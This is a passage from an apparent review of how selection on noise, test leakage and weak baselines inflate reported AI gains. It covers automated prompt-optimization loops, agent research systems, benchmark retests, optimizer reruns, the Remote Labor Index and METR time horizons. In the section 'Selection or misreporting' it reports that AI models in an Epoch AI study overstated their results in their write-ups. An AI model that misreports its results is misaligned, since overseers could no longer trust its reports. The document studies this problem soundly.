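GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation questions as with 256. Hu and Tang gave every run the same number of scored answers, so runs with fewer questions could try many more versions. In a longer comparison on TREC, GEPA collected 91 versions with 16 questions and 9 with 256, and the real gains were 18.5 and 19.0 points, respectively. However, only the 256-question set gave a roughly accurate estimate of the gain.

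For MIPROv2, the list of candidates was nearly the same with or without better measurement, so better measurement could help only in choosing among them. It doubled the real gain on TREC but required sixteen times as much scoring.

A system that starts from a good instruction has less real improvement left to find, so luck can make up nearly all of its reported gain. Hu and Tang restarted their own loop from an instruction that an earlier run had produced. With 16 questions, the loop reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. When they restarted GEPA from its own best program, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. The researchers added half of the loop's eight runs per setting after seeing the first results, which weakens the statistical tests, but both halves showed the same pattern.

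### Auditing a loop with new questions

A developer can correct the reported gain by scoring the first and the latest instruction on questions that the loop never used for selection. Hu and Tang compared this audit with other estimates in 151 runs that each used 16 questions for selection. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points.

| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
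| The loop's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own score after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 new questions | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 new questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 new questions | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit with 64 questions requires 128 scored answers, a tenth as many as the loop uses to choose its candidates. The audit removes the average bias, but its typical error of about 6 points is nearly as large as the average real gain. Hu and Tang estimate that a developer needs a few hundred questions to recognize a gain of a few points.

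Shrinkage required no extra answers and removed most of the average bias, but in individual settings its error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It shrinks each candidate's score toward the average of its round, and when the selection set is reused, that average also contains luck.

The experiments covered only written instructions, fixed scoring rules and models with at most 27 billion parameters. A loop that edits software or uses a language model as a judge will have more kinds of noise, so it will probably overstate the selected result by more.

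### Reusing a program or implementing its idea again

The same idea can lead to many different programs, so when an automated researcher finds one that scores well, it may be an unusually successful version. People may still conclude from its score that the idea is good. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between how good an idea is and how well its winning program scores. AI agents implemented simple ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as dropping uninformative columns of the data or stopping training early. Over three rounds of experiments, the agents made 3,048 attempts on 31 data sets.

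The main comparison comes from the last round, which covered 18 data sets. Each data set had four ideas, and agents wrote five programs for each idea. The researchers picked the idea with the best average score on development data, and then the best of its five programs. They then used separate final data to compare that program with twelve new ones that agents wrote from the same description. They did this with two kinds of agent, one restricted to a few steps and one that could read and edit files more freely. The table shows the average gains over the unmodified classifier, in points of accuracy.

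| | Restricted agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program on the development data | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Chosen program on the final data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea on the final data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second is partly due to the ordinary winner's curse, but the final data also differed in other ways, and the programs had more data to train on.

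The second and third rows differ by 0.38 and 0.45 points, with 95% intervals from 0.08 to 0.82 and from 0.05 to 1.12. Anyone who reuses the winning program keeps this part of the gain, but it came from luck in that particular implementation, so implementing the idea again would not be expected to reproduce it. It made up about four-fifths of the restricted agent's gain on the final data and more than half of the freer agent's.

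These averages depend heavily on a few data sets. On the median data set, the difference was only 0.03 points for the restricted agent and 0.02 for the freer one. Leaving out a single data set could reduce the averages to 0.20 and 0.14. Some of the difference also arose because new programs that failed to run or departed from the idea counted against its score. When Ning and colleagues included only programs that an AI judge considered faithful to the description, the difference for the freer agent was 0.33 points, but leaving out one data set reduced it to 0.01. The study therefore shows that the difference can be large, but gives no reliable figure for a typical task.

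The study also compared two pairs of methods for choosing an idea. The first pair judged each idea by one program or by the average of five, and the second by the average of three programs or by the best of three. There was no clear difference in any of the four main tests, two for each kind of agent. In each test, the two methods did equally well on 8 to 11 of the 18 data sets, so the study had little chance of detecting a small benefit.

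### A search that fitted its six examples

The largest gap between a selection score and a fresh measurement comes from a side experiment in *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how quickly AI agents can operate a computer. Running a full benchmark on such agents can cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers wanted a small subset of tasks that would predict a model's score on all of them. They asked a coding agent to invent methods for choosing 32 of 107 tasks and predicting the full score from the results.

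The agent had the results of six models. To test each method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models and measured its error on the one left out, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The agent saw the average error and tried to reduce it. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

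Each test was valid on its own, because the method had not used the results of the model it was predicting. But the agent adjusted its method after every result, so it gradually fitted all six models, much as the attack on competition leaderboards fitted the hidden answers. The final error of 4.00 is uncertain because only one model was held back, but the almost perfect selection score clearly came with no visible improvement.

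### Noise gates and repeated measurement

Some developers build protection against noise into the improvement loop. *AutoScientists*, a system by Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), has a team of AI agents run machine-learning experiments and share a current best program, the "champion". If a program becomes champion because noise made it look better than it is, all later work builds on it. The researchers call this "champion pollution" and use a noise gate to prevent it.

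The gate compares a candidate's measured gain with the standard deviation of repeated runs of the same program. If the gain is more than two standard deviations, the candidate immediately becomes the new champion. If the gain is positive but smaller, the system runs the candidate again with a new random seed and accepts it only if it beats the champion again. The system estimates the noise from these pairs of runs, so it needs no extra experiments.

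The table gives the gate's expected effect if the noise is normal and the champion's true value is known exactly. The true effect of a change is measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| True effect | Chance of acceptance after one win | Chance with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| +1 | 84% | 73% |
| +2 | 98% | 97% |

The gate stops most harmful changes and lets most good ones through. But a worthless change still has a one in four chance of passing, so if a team of agents proposes ten of them, at least one will probably pass. A second run with a new seed uses the same validation data, so the gate cannot detect a program that does well only on those data.

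Gao and colleagues did not test the system without its gate, so the gate's actual benefit is unknown, but their results allow a rough check of how much luck could have contributed. In one test, the agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, measured by an error score where lower is better. Over 93 experiments they lowered the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730, and scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.0007. If all 93 programs had been equally good, the best would have looked better than its true value by about 0.0017 on average. Luck in the random seed could therefore explain about a third of the 0.0047 improvement. The researchers count seven accepted improvements, although one was a new measurement of the starting program's noise.

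Another of their experiments was a stronger test. The agents developed a method for predicting how mutations affect a protein, using data on one protein interaction, and raised the correlation with laboratory results from 0.747 to 0.840. The researchers then applied the method, unchanged, to all 217 data sets in the benchmark, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. This gain was about half as large. Selection could explain the difference, but so could the choice of the first data set, which the researchers picked because the existing method did badly on it, leaving more room for improvement.

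Tian and colleagues, whose agents rewrite the software around a language model, measured each candidate four times on 48 development tasks. After accepting a change, they measured the new version four more times, and candidates in the next round had to beat this new score. Remeasuring removes luck in individual runs from the score to beat, but not luck in which tasks the test includes, so they also kept 72 tasks out of the search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller of their two main models gained 0.143 on the development tasks and 0.133 on the held-out tasks. The larger gained 0.056 and 0.119. Neither result suggests that the development scores overstated the gains by much, so careful measurement can make the gains reported by such a loop roughly accurate.

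Other audits of self-improvement are less favourable. Tian and colleagues report that *Rethinking the evaluation of harness evolution for agents* (2026), which examines the same kind of system, shows that the rewritten software fits the benchmark too closely when researchers use the same tasks to search for improvements and to report results. Hu and Tang cite the study's finding that the rewritten software does not consistently outperform the original when the original gets the same amount of computation for solving the tasks. This second objection applies even to gains that hold up on new tasks, because a simpler use of the computation might have achieved as much.

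*Phantom gains* (2026) audits self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. According to Hu and Tang, it compares the gains with a measured null, the apparent gain expected when nothing has improved, and finds that some gains can be artifacts of the evaluation. Developers of any self-improvement loop could make a similar comparison by feeding it changes that do nothing, such as copies of the current program run with new seeds, and recording how much progress it reports.

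### Selection or misreporting

An automated researcher can also exaggerate in its written report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

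This could happen through selection, if a model accurately reports its best score but that score was lucky, or through misreporting, if it claims a higher score than it ever measured. The final gains of 15% and 2% are compatible with either, so they are not evidence of a winner's curse. Checking the experiment logs could distinguish the two. Selection is the likely cause if the claimed score appears in the logs and falls when someone repeats the run. If the score is not in the logs, the report is wrong in a way that statistical correction cannot fix.

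Outsiders can rarely make this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. The developers of 83% of them had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

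## Retests of published machine-learning advances

Outsiders rarely see the full record of a search, but they can retest its published result. They can score existing models on newly collected test items, or rerun a published method against an older one that they have tuned just as carefully. Both kinds of retest often give lower figures than the originals. Harder test items, leaked answers and badly tuned baselines usually explain more of the drop than luck does, in cases where researchers can separate the causes.

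### How to recognize selection on noise

When scores drop on new questions, the lower-ranked models can help to separate luck from memorization or harder questions. Harder questions lower every score, while selection on noise makes the top-ranked models fall further than the rest. Suppose ten models would each get 80% of all questions of a given kind right, and they answer 2,000 of them with independent noise of 0.9 points. On average, the top model will score 1.4 points above 80% and the bottom model 1.4 points below. On new questions of the same difficulty, the top model should fall by 1.4 points and the bottom model should rise by 1.4. If the new questions are 5 points harder, the top model should fall by 6.4 points and the bottom model by 3.6.

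Researchers often plot new scores against old ones and fit a line. If the new items are equally hard, noise makes the expected slope equal to the reliability of the old scores, which is below 1. But when the models range from very weak to very strong, the reliability is so close to 1 that the slope is too, even if the leader was lucky. The close rivals at the top are then more informative than the fitted line.

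Leaked answers can also make top-ranked models fall on a retest, because models that memorized the old items tend to rank high on them and then score much lower on new ones. The size of the fall helps distinguish leakage from luck. Luck can add only a few standard deviations of the noise to a score, so a much larger fall needs another explanation.

### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are sets of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition models. They often tuned their models directly on the test images, which could have inflated the scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could.

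Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the later gains had come from tuning to the old images, newer models would have improved less on the new images than on the old ones.

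| Test and model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Fall (points) | Distance moved on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |

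The last column follows from a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration. Each image has a difficulty, each program has a skill, and the normal curve converts the gap between them into the chance of a correct answer. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, every program should move down the curve by the same distance. The best CIFAR-10 program fell from 98.4% to 95.5% accuracy, which corresponds to a move from 2.14 to 1.70 standard deviations, or about 0.45.

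On this scale, accuracy fell by almost the same amount for all the CIFAR-10 models. The slope of 1.7 may therefore arise because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which keeps the scores of strong models close together on an easy test. It does not necessarily mean that newer models classify harder images better. On ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly more for the best model than for the old AlexNet. The difference is equivalent to one or two percentage points of accuracy and could be due to overfitting by the best model, but greater variety in the new images would have the same effect.

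Luck can explain very little of the 11-point fall on ImageNet. The original test has 50,000 images, so a score of 83% has a standard error of 0.17 points. Even the best of a million equally good models with independent noise would score only about 0.8 points too high.

Recht and colleagues found a more likely cause by changing how they chose the images. They asked online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object, and recorded how often the workers picked each one. When the new images matched the original ones in how often workers picked them, accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When the new test used only the images picked most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Both sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, so a seemingly minor choice about which images to keep changed the scores by about 14 points.

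The retest provides less evidence about small leads. The top ImageNet model originally beat the fourth-placed one by 0.4 points, and the two tied on the new images. A winner's curse would produce that tie, but so could the noise in each new score, which is also about 0.4 points. Recht and colleagues also note that they can't rule out overfitting that lowers all models' new scores equally, since it would look the same as harder images.

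### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions largely avoid the problem of new test items being harder than the old ones, because the public and private items usually come from a random split of one test set. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

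In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points, and positive and negative gaps were about equally common. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a split that was not truly random, and the other four had small test sets or data from very few people.

An average over all submissions could hide a winner's curse, so the researchers also examined the top tenth by public score. In two of the four competitions with the most submissions, this group showed almost no gap between public and private scores. In the third, the private scores were higher. In the fourth, a contest to predict insurance purchases, they were about 1 point lower.

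Luck probably explains only part of that one-point gap. The contest had about 60,000 public and 139,000 private items, and the top submissions were right about 55% of the time. With a random split, a submission's public and private scores would typically differ by 0.24 points. Even if all the submissions had been equally good and their noise independent, the top tenth's public scores would have been only about 0.4 points too high on average. Some competitors had probably adapted their models to the public scores.

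In a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, also shows competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, but it chose them because of those gaps.

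### Similar models share their luck

The theory of reused test sets allows much more overfitting than these retests found. In the leaderboard attack described earlier, a few hundred random submissions inflated a score by several points. The largest Kaggle competition in the study had 35,000 submissions and showed no comparable effect.

One reason is that real models make similar errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent.

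The models therefore differed on 15% of the images, rather than the 38% expected if their errors were independent. The noise in the difference between two scores grows with the square root of this share, so it was about 37% smaller. For equally good models, the winner's curse shrinks by the same proportion.

Similarity between models also limits how much tuning can gain from luck. The attacker's random answers varied freely on every item, which provided many lucky patterns to combine. Trained models mostly succeed and fail on the same images, even with different settings. Mania and colleagues found that similarity stayed high throughout two large automatic searches on CIFAR-10. They calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point, with 95% probability, if researchers fix the models in advance. Taking similarity into account raises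 the number of models about fourfold.

Researchers' habits may help too. Recht and colleagues suggest that the field has in effect followed the Ladder by building mainly on methods that beat the previous record.

### Where small tests make winners unreliable

The reassuring results come mostly from large tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to guard against overfitting. Some of their outliers had far fewer, including one competition with a public test of 90 items and another with a private test of 100. A third competition had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller.

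Medical researchers often have limited data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) argue in *Machine learning for medical imaging* that problems with the data and incentives to optimize for publication are holding back the analysis of medical images.

A winning margin on a small test can mean little. Suppose 30 teams each submit a program that diagnoses 85% of patients correctly, and the test has 200 patients. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If half of the noise variance is common to all the programs, the winner will score about 3.6 points too high on average and beat the runner-up by about 0.8 points, even though the programs are equally good. A real advantage of 1 point would therefore be almost impossible to recognize.

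### Grade-school arithmetic

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so leaked test questions are a more obvious threat than repeated tuning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a private test of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" tested models on new problems that were matched with unusual care to the difficulty of those in GSM8K. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. When asked to find the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

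Some later models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time scored almost the same. On a test of this size, the score of a model that solves 80% of the problems has noise of about 1.2 points. Picking the best of 100 equally good models would overstate the winner's score by at most 2.9 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the largest drops. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems also tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorization.

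Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems. This resembles a winner's curse, in which top-ranked results tend to fall most on retesting, but Zhang, Da and colleagues attribute it to developers who targeted GSM8K. Both explanations may be partly right, since a developer who tries many versions on one test and keeps the best selects for both luck and familiarity with its questions.

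Even the models with the largest drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it still solved more than half of them, so its original score had overstated a real achievement.

### Does leakage change the ranking?

If all models have seen the same questions, their scores can be too high while their ranking is still correct. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers of 47 public models to questions from four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

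To check that their method could detect leakage, the researchers applied it to models that others had deliberately trained on test questions. On GSM8K, one such model fell 17 places when the questions were reworded, while a model trained only on legitimate practice questions did not fall.

Rewording is a good test for memorized text but a poor one for the winner's curse, because a benchmark that happens to contain many questions that suit a model will still suit it after rewording. Removing that luck requires entirely new questions. Xiao and Cheng also compared the original ranking with one based on newly written questions and found a correlation of 0.972. This is still very high, though slightly lower than with reworded questions, as expected from the noise in a different set of questions. However, a correlation across 47 models of very different ability can't rule out changes in order among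 a few models of similar ability, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

A ranking of models can change a lot when some models' training data includes more of the test answers than others'. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested language models on 208 forecasting questions. Some of the events happened before a model's training data ended, so the data may have included the outcome. The ranking on the 94 questions without this problem had a correlation of only 0.53 with the ranking on all 208. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Noise probably contributed too, because it can shift an accuracy score on 94 questions by about 5 points.

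*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports an even clearer case among models that had completed only the first stage of training. After answering a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write out other questions from the same test with their correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval this way. The researchers recalculated the scores of four models on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. This correction may be too harsh, because a model might be able to solve a problem it has also memorized.

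### Current models on new and altered tasks

New exams regularly supply fresh questions. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 language models on recent mathematics competitions. Many scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school contest, than on the 2025 edition. The researchers suspect that the older problems had leaked into training data, though a harder 2025 exam would also lower the scores. Similar versions of eight of the 2025 problems were already online before the exam.

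MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark to test whether models adapt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% in this retest, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Falls of 13 and 16 points are too large to attribute to chance, particularly since the altered tasks keep much of the original content. But because both fell by similar amounts, the results don't show whether the models were tuned to the old tasks or the new tasks are harder.

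Other evidence suggests that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had seen material from at least one benchmark. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark, its output included requirements that appear only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists leakage and flawed tests among the reasons for abandoning that benchmark.

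A harder benchmark can also spread out models' scores. In October 2026, the software company Cognition published a new version of its programming benchmark with larger tasks and stricter grading. The table uses the scores in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
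| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

The two leading models fell least, whereas selection on noise would tend to make them fall most. Their lead on the old version was therefore not mainly luck. But the new version also differs in difficulty and in the kinds of task, and these changes could hide a winner's curse of a point or two.

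Recent retests give good evidence of leakage and narrow skill in some current models, but they do not precisely measure the winner's curse. To do that, researchers would need to score many closely ranked models on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, with nothing else changed.

### Rerunning optimizers with equal tuning

Researchers can use new test items to check whether a trained model is as good as it seemed, but to check whether a new training method is better, they have to train models again. Wen and colleagues did this in their large study of optimizers, described earlier. The claimed speedups over AdamW shrank to at most 1.4 times, and to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

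Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. For each one, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the model's prediction error (its loss), and continued until no change helped. They then estimated each other optimizer's speedup over AdamW, which is 1.4 if AdamW would need 1.4 times as much data to reach the same loss.

The baseline was weak because many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an older language model. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was twice as fast as AdamW with the copied settings might therefore be no better than AdamW with a good learning rate. The SOAP paper tuned its AdamW baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to the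 new measurements.

When a claimed speedup of 2 times falls to 1.1 times, the better baseline accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop, since it lowers the speedup to 1.4 times at best. The larger model size accounts for the rest. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup no longer improved results on other tests. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks, and those trained with Muon, one of the best new optimizers, averaged 67.0%.

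The study can't show how much selection on noise contributed to the original claims, because Wen and colleagues changed the tuning, the data and often the model size at the same time. Isolating the effect of luck would require repeating each original comparison with the original settings, changing only the random seeds.

A rough calculation suggests that seed luck alone could not produce a twofold speedup. A 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation, because loss falls so slowly as computation increases, according to Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. In the AutoScientists experiment described earlier, scores from repeated runs of a small language model had a standard deviation of about 0.07%. If loss generally varies this little, the best of 1,000 equally good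 optimizers would look about 5% faster than it is. That error is negligible if the claimed speedup is 2 times, but it is about half of the claimed gain if the speedup is 1.1 times.

Equal tuning also reduces the winner's curse. If researchers try 100 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, picking the best run inflates only the new method's score. Trying 100 settings for each inflates both scores, and the two errors roughly cancel in the comparison if the noise is similar. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends a comparable tuning budget for every method and lists nine groups of settings to tune for AdamW alone.

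### A rerun in which the gain held

Qiu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about some of the same optimizers. They found that Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo trained models about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the conflict to how researchers choose settings for larger models. Trying many settings on a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually find good ones on small models and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for how the learning rate should change with a model's width and depth, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. The speedup persisted as models grew when they followed these rules, but quickly disappeared when they used incorrect ones.

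This explanation is plausible for the results of Wen and colleagues, who also extrapolated their settings to 1.2 billion parameters. They checked the extrapolated settings for AdamW against a full search, and the results came very close to the best one found. But the extrapolated settings for the new optimizers could have been worse, which would have hidden part of those optimizers' gain. The explanation remains unproven because the two studies also differ in other ways, including how much data they used for each model size.

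A failed rerun is therefore not always more accurate than the original result, because poor tuning of the new method understates its gain, just as a weak baseline overstates it. For these optimizers, the evidence supports a gain of between 1.1 and 1.4 times at about a billion parameters. The models in both studies were far smaller than the leading ones, although other developers had already used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters.

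### How much training runs vary

Researchers can measure luck directly with smaller models because they can repeat the training many times. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) did this in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* for five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They changed one source of randomness at a time and trained each model 200 times per source.

The choice of data caused the most variance. The random starting weights, which researchers most often vary, generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the whole search for good settings 20 times produced results that varied about as much as those from different starting weights.

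The average published improvement on the benchmarks studied was about two standard deviations of the total variation between runs. If a new method is exactly as good as the old one and a researcher runs each once, the new method will appear better by at least that much about 8% of the time. If the researcher tries ten such methods, each with its own run of the old one, there is a 56% chance that at least one will look like an average-sized advance.

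Single runs also miss many real advances. In simulations based on the five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues tested the rule of accepting a new method if it wins one comparison by the average published margin. The rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and rejected about 75% of those that were meaningfully better. They recommend instead making many paired runs of the new and old methods, and accepting the new one if the results rule out chance and are compatible with a win rate of at least 75%. This lowered false acceptances to about 5% and false rejections to about 30%.

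In one set of experiments, 100 measurements with a new search for settings each time took 1,070 hours, while a single search followed by 100 varied runs took 21. The faster method worked much better when the researchers varied the data and all other sources of randomness. When they varied only the starting weights, even 100 runs were no more informative than about two fully independent repetitions.

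## How far reported breakthroughs overstate frontier capability

An overstatement of 3 points can account for all of a claimed 2-point advance but little of a 40-point one. The largest recent gains on AI tests are many times larger than the noise, so luck explains little of them. Luck matters much more when someone announces a record set by a small margin or a sudden acceleration.

### A sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index

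The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Half of the 240 projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three people compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the majority find the agent's work at least as good. The best agent at the time, Manus, achieved 2.5%. A year later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the model's product page.

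These percentages are 6 and 99 successes out of 240 projects. The standard error of a success rate p on n projects is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.0 point for the first score and 3.2 points for the second. The rise of 38.8 points is about 12 times its standard error.

Even if Anthropic had secretly tested 10,000 equally good systems with independent noise and published only the best score, that score would be about 12 points too high, which would account for less than half of the rise.

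Other comparisons on the same index are much less certain. The table adds scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table's standard errors treat the two scores in each comparison as independent, but the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because all the agents attempt the same projects.

| Comparison | Successes out of 240 | Gain (points) | Standard error of the gain |
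|---|---|---|---|
| Manus to Fable 5.2 | 6 to 99 | 38.8 | 3.3 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 43 to 99 | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 20 to 38 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 | 15 to 20 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Opus 5.5 | 50 to 51 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

The starting score was probably a little too high, which would make the later rise look smaller than it was. The six agents in the original study completed 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 projects. These counts vary less than independent noise alone would produce among six equally good agents, so the shrinkage method sets their reliability to zero and puts Manus at the group's average of 1.7%. However, Mazeika and colleagues did find meaningful differences between the agents when judges compared their work directly.

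Disagreement among the human judges adds little noise. Two judges gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time. If judges err independently and equally often in both directions, each is wrong about 3% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong on less than one project in 240. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

Replacing the human judges with AI causes much larger errors. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. These errors are several times the standard error, and repeating the measurement would not remove them. For a new score on this index, it is therefore more important to know who graded it than to allow for luck.

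The rise also reflects improvements in the tools and support given to the models. For its recent tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work until it was satisfactory or the budget ran out. These improvements count as real progress in what the best AI systems can do, but they make the rise larger than the improvement in the language models alone.

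### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve for each agent:

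chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human completion time and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon h is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

METR's procedure guards against one kind of winner's curse. METR chooses the software around each model using a small development set, then runs the resulting agent six times on every task in a separate, larger test set, so a lucky score on the development set doesn't raise the reported time horizon.

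The horizons are still very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the model was close to solving the whole set. METR (2026) computes the intervals by repeatedly resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

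On a logarithmic scale, this interval corresponds to a standard error of about a factor of 1.9. If three equally good models had independent noise of that size, the longest measured horizon would be too long by a factor of about 1.7. Cotra puts the long-run trend at slightly less than two doublings a year, so this error equals about five months of progress. The true error is probably smaller because the models attempt the same tasks.

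Such an error is large compared with the gap between two successive models but tiny compared with the whole trend, since horizons grew more than a thousandfold from 2019 through 2025.

In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new horizons generally fell within the earlier intervals. This is mildly reassuring, though the intervals are wide enough to contain some substantial errors too.

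Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on that task set are unreliable. Its November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

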